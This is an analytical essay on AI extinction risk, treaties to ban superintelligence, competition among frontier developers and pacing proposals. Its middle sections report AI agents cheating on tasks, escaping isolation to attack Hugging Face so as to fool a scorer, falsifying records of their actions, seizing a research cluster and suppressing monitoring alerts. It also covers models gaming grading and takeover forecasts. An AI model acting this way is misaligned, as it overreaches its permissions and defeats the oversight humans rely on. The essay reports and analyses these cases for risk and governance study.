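Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They also write that the situation is "not hopeless", which is consistent because people could still prevent superintelligence from being built. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 95% without a lasting halt and 10% with one, and the chance of such a halt at 20%. Their overall chance of extinction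 is then 78%, and about four fifths of the 22% chance of survival comes from the possibility of a halt. Some of this hope is new, since Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable" in 2022, according to Lawfare.

If somebody can always be expected to deploy, it is less clear why a ban would hold. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who worry about this are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Such a leader might take the gamble, but one who expected certain death would not. It adds that if a few leaders remained unconvinced, an alliance of countries whose leaders did fear for their lives could deter them, by force if necessary.

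This depends on the major powers agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger. If they accepted something like Carlsmith's original 5% estimate, some would be tempted to continue in secret, and the others might not risk a war to stop them. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the non-proliferation regime, and the world has survived because North Korea hasn't used them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence would itself be the disaster, so a ban would have to prevent even one country from doing what North Korea did.

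MIRI proposed a treaty in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* explains the main terms. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. Developers would need approval for any training run that uses more than 10^22 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps that chips perform), and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. That limit is less than a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored site.

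The treaty also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, because these would let people build dangerous systems with less hardware. If someone tried to build superintelligence, countries could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facility. A council, made up at first of the United States and China, would run the system by unanimous agreement. Either country could therefore delay an inspection, although each would keep watching the other with its own intelligence services.

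Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that the treaty they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. They acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes on its website that monitoring can't last forever and that humanity will need another solution. In the meantime, Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, so that they have a better chance of solving alignment.

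*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against an international project to build superintelligence safely. It says that such a project would need a ban everywhere else to give it enough time, and that nobody in it would know how to make superintelligence safe, which cooperation wouldn't change.

Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) argues against smaller measures, including violence by individuals, because someone else would deploy anyway. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Yudkowsky writes, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it would have bought. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, he argues, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He is probably right that no single attack or resignation could end the race. But if a treaty is the only hope and governments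 aren't ready to sign one, a delay could still be valuable.

Yudkowsky doesn't think it matters much that some companies are more careful than others, though the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic believed it would make a difference. The Decoder's *"If anyone builds it, everyone dies," researchers warn* quotes him calling OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack" and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but adding that "none of this makes a difference".

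### Building it before someone less careful does

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes a similar argument in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It calls its position a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

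Starting a more careful company works only if others will build the technology anyway, the new company doesn't make them go faster, and it really is more careful than they are.

Many people accept that if one developer held back from building a dangerous AI, others would build it anyway. Even Yudkowsky grants that if one AI researcher quits, another will take the job. But others might build it a year later or 20 years later, and the difference matters if people would use the extra time well. The belief that others will build it can also be self-fulfilling, because each developer that acts on it gives the others more reason to believe it.

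The industry's history casts doubt on the assumption that a new company won't speed up the others. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google. Some of its staff later left to found Anthropic because they wanted more emphasis on safety, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google. Each time, people who distrusted the existing developers added another one, and in most of the race models an extra competitor makes everyone less careful. OpenAI tried to limit this problem in its 2018 charter, which promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements.

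Even a careful newcomer can raise the risk that someone deploys a misaligned AI. Suppose four developers each have an independent 10% chance of deploying one, so there is a 34% chance that at least one does. If a fifth developer joins with a 5% chance, the total rises to 38%. To cancel the risk it added, the newcomer would have to reduce each rival's chance to about 8.8%, perhaps by sharing its safety research. If its entry makes the rivals race harder and raises their chances to 12% each, the total is 40% even if the newcomer is perfectly safe. But if the newcomer, with its 5% chance, replaces one of the original four and the others stay at 10%, the total falls to 31%.

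If a careful company builds powerful AI first but a less careful one would still deploy a misaligned AI a year later, the leader has to use its position to prevent this. It could do so by force, which has all the problems of a pivotal act, or by influencing rivals and governments.

A company founded on this reasoning also may not stay more careful than its rivals. People who start AI companies are likely to be unusually optimistic about managing the danger, for the same reason that in the unilateralist's curse the most optimistic member of a group makes the decision. Competition then puts careful companies at a disadvantage.

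Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company was founded on the same argument. Taken alone, this argument would justify continuing at any level of danger as long as some rival seemed worse. Anthropic can still take other precautions, such as more thorough testing, but these matter less if the system is too dangerous for anyone to build.

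Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defends working at the frontier. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rejects the common view that the AI race is a coordination problem, a prisoner's dilemma in which every developer wishes it could slow down but feels forced to race. If many of them want to go fast anyway, one company's withdrawal would do little to slow the others down. A voluntary agreement wouldn't do much either, which strengthens the case for a law that binds everyone. Some companies may be more willing to slow down than he thought, since the leaders of several publicly supported doing so in September 2026.

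Karnofsky thinks humanity is handling AI about as badly as possible, but he still gives roughly even odds that things will go well if it stays reckless. This is probably his most important disagreement with Yudkowsky. A somewhat more careful company could make a real difference if the odds are close to even, but who builds the AI hardly matters if nearly every attempt ends in extinction. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Karnofsky thinks Anthropic is successfully walking a "thin line" while racing to win.

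Karnofsky has also said that if he ran such a company, he would stop if an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and rivals to act, or whether they would dismiss it and carry on.

Carlsmith made a more hesitant case in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He wrote that AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic itself could cause this. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and he supports the right kind of global ban on superintelligence until people know much better how to build it safely. Even so, he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. A company at the frontier can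 demonstrate good ways to test for danger, share credible evidence of it and support regulation, and he thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race.

This is a better argument than the one about someone less careful, because it doesn't require Anthropic to win. It does require the company to use its influence as Carlsmith hopes. One reader objected that many Anthropic employees seem to share his fears, but the company's official lobbying doesn't seem to reflect them. Others worried about his decision to accept shares in the company, at least for now, because a decision to stop could cost him a lot of money. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He also thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone. Three months later, the company stopped promising to take that kind of step.

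Other critics reject Anthropic's claim to be the careful developer. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. According to The Next Web, the signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and range from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter *AISN #86* (November 2026).

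Anthropic could accept that it is not safe and still argue that it is safer than whoever would replace it. Even if that is true, the risk could still be unacceptable. Carlsmith wrote when he joined the company that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has a plan that would make the risk acceptable.

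## How many developers there are in 2026 and what restrains them

The number of developers who could deploy a dangerous AI depends on how capable it has to be. Only a few companies can train a model as strong as the best of 2026. Far more people can run a model that matches the best of 2025, and doing so keeps getting cheaper.

### Who can deploy what

The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Training at that level takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which most countries can't get. Even China is well behind. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's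 best chips use more energy for the same work. The concentration of chips supports Aschenbrenner's view that governments could control dangerous AI by controlling computing power.

Matching an older model is much easier. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $10,000 today will cost about $770 in a year and $60 in two. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. These are the costs of running a model. Training a new one is still expensive, but developers can avoid that expense by using a model that another developer has published.

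Several developers do this by releasing "open weights", a model's trained parameters, which anyone with enough hardware can run or alter. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka identified Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot had published its weights on 4 November. If misaligned AI becomes dangerous at a certain level of ability, a handful of companies will decide what happens when AI first reaches that level, but unless something changes, many more people will be deciding a year or so later.

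A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can train away the safeguards. Correcting a problem then requires finding and stopping every dangerous copy.

To prevent misuse, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its model's training data before releasing the model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model kept about five sixths of its gain over its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Hacking skills would also help a misaligned system to spread, and someone with the weights could try to teach the model the missing material.

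A common reply is that by the time such a system is freely available, defenders will have stronger models and will have used them to find and fix the weaknesses it could exploit. This is a good reply if the threat is an old model and the defenders' own models are trustworthy, but not if the misaligned system is the strongest in the world. Slowing down the leading companies would shrink the defenders' advantage unless the followers slowed down too.

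Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if the leading American developers slowed down, their followers would too, because there would be less to copy. Chinese companies learn partly by training on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, and they could also steal American algorithms. The number of capable developers therefore depends partly on what the leaders do.

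### How much the developers differ

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Two of these models come from the same company, yet their results differ almost as much as those of the best and worst models in the test. Counting developers is therefore a rough way to count risks, because each developer deploys several systems and may be much more careful with some than with others.

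Large differences in risk between developers also limit how much the careful ones can reduce the total risk. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying a misaligned AI, the chance that at least one does is 40%. If one of them has a 50% chance instead, the total is 68%, and it only falls to 60% if the other nine halve their risk. These numbers are invented, and a cheating rate can't be used in their place.

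The low scores are not very reassuring, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Cheating on a task, however, is much weaker evidence of danger than seeking power. An agent that takes a shortcut to a high score may not seek money, computing power or influence over what happens to it after the task. But if the shortcut requires access the agent doesn't have, cheating can become much closer to power-seeking, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

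### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it uses for customers. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

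About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's automated scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in, although their reasoning identified it as outside their task and unethical. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and had some success on a small scale.

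OpenAI's staff missed several chances to stop this. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that one team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant it was. OpenAI wasn't running its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff discovered the activity on 19 July, and by then the agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

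Nobody chose to release these agents, but their escape counts as a misaligned deployment because it gave them influence on the world. The developer responsible was a leading company that made serious mistakes, not a reckless outsider. People stopped the agents, and the damage was very small compared with Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. In late August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold. It still released GPT-6 Astra and two other models in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But on 28 September it confirmed that it wouldn't release their successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems cited the model's high levels of deception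 and its willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This is good evidence that a company in a race can hold back a valuable product because it is misaligned. But the delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026). The new model's low cheating rate suggests that OpenAI may have used the time well.

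California responded by suing OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). He wants a court to order the company to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

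*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair defence, but a fault that all the leading developers share is more worrying because it is harder to correct. Bonta also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A security alert exposed the July attack.

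So far the reaction has been stronger than Soares's predictions about warning shots would suggest, but much weaker than the bans Carlsmith expected after a mass-casualty disaster. The attack harmed too few people to show who is right about a larger one.

### The plan to slow down

By late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down because AI is increasingly building its own successors and because a swarm like the one in July, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the danger from the weaker models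 of the time. He writes that even an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
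3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman agreed that AI development needs to slow down and promised similar access at OpenAI, and that Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows both the value and the limits of outside access. The evaluators were free to share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That reason is sensible, but the redactions mean that rivals and the public have to take much of the assessment on trust. A single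 assessment is also less than the permanent access that Amodei promised.

The second step has produced proposals but no agreed limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures for pretraining loss, which is measured before the later stages of training and shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He suggested that developers commit to "common limits" based partly on this measure, and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve and described several drawbacks.

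The main problem with limiting pretraining loss is that later training can make a model much more capable without changing that loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The limit would have missed the whole improvement. It would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

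Companies could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score, however clever it was. An auditor would spot this trick but might miss a subtler one, and Pachocki doesn't name an auditor. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also worry that companies would store up better training methods and then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted or broken. They still support the idea because it would gain time and people could improve the rules later. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead suggest checking companies' records of how they use their chips, and think that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

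The figures available by November showed no slowdown. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Most of this progress came before Amodei's essay, so we can't tell from it whether his plan has failed. But at this pace, a slow negotiation would leave little time. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when OpenAI's measure is between 0.68 and 0.70, and at the recent rate a developer would pass through that range in about seven weeks.

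Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. On 18 September, six days after the news of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption to allow safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He is right about the first step, which each company can take alone, but competition law usually prevents competitors from agreeing to limit the speed of progress.

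Donald Trump has been another obstacle. His first reaction to the debate was to call AI risks a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). By November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they kept the United States close to China or ahead of it (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). In August the White House had a plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, which Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought might effectively slow the race. Strict vetting looks unlikely while Trump opposes robust regulation.

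Amodei wants an agreement with China, while Anthropic wants the US government to stop China from buying the most advanced chips. The chip ban could make a slowdown less risky for the United States by protecting its lead, but it also gives China a reason to distrust the offer. Amodei argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would give up little strategic advantage.

Developers of open-weight models would be outside any deal among American companies. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than eight weeks after Amodei's essay. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. Limits on open weights could well benefit Anthropic, but a published model is still hard to recall.

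### What the state laws can stop

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar rules from the start of 2027. It is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

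None of these requirements lets an official block a release. They may still prevent some bad deployments, because a company that has to publish its safety rules and explain its accidents has more to lose by being careless. But the penalties are small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a reporting deadline can't stop an incident that nobody has noticed.

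After Amodei's essay, Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that could block the most advanced models if tests showed they were unsafe. Such a law would do much more than the state laws to stop a careless American company, but it would do little about model weights published abroad.

### How much time there is

In 2022 Paul Christiano expected aligned systems to reduce the danger gradually, but he now sees a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). He worries that training rewards AI for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The July attack looks like an early case of this. If he is right, the danger comes largely from a training method that the leading companies share, so reducing their number from ten to three would not make anyone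 much safer unless the three also used the time to fix that method.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are less alarmed in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast its effects arrive. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on more open-ended ones.

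Their argument is convincing for hospitals and government departments, which can take years to adopt a new tool. It is less convincing for AI companies, which already let agents do much of their research, and for hacking, where answers can be checked. Kapoor and his colleagues also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They are probably right about this even if Christiano's forecast is correct, because people will have to live with whatever open-weight models developers have already released.
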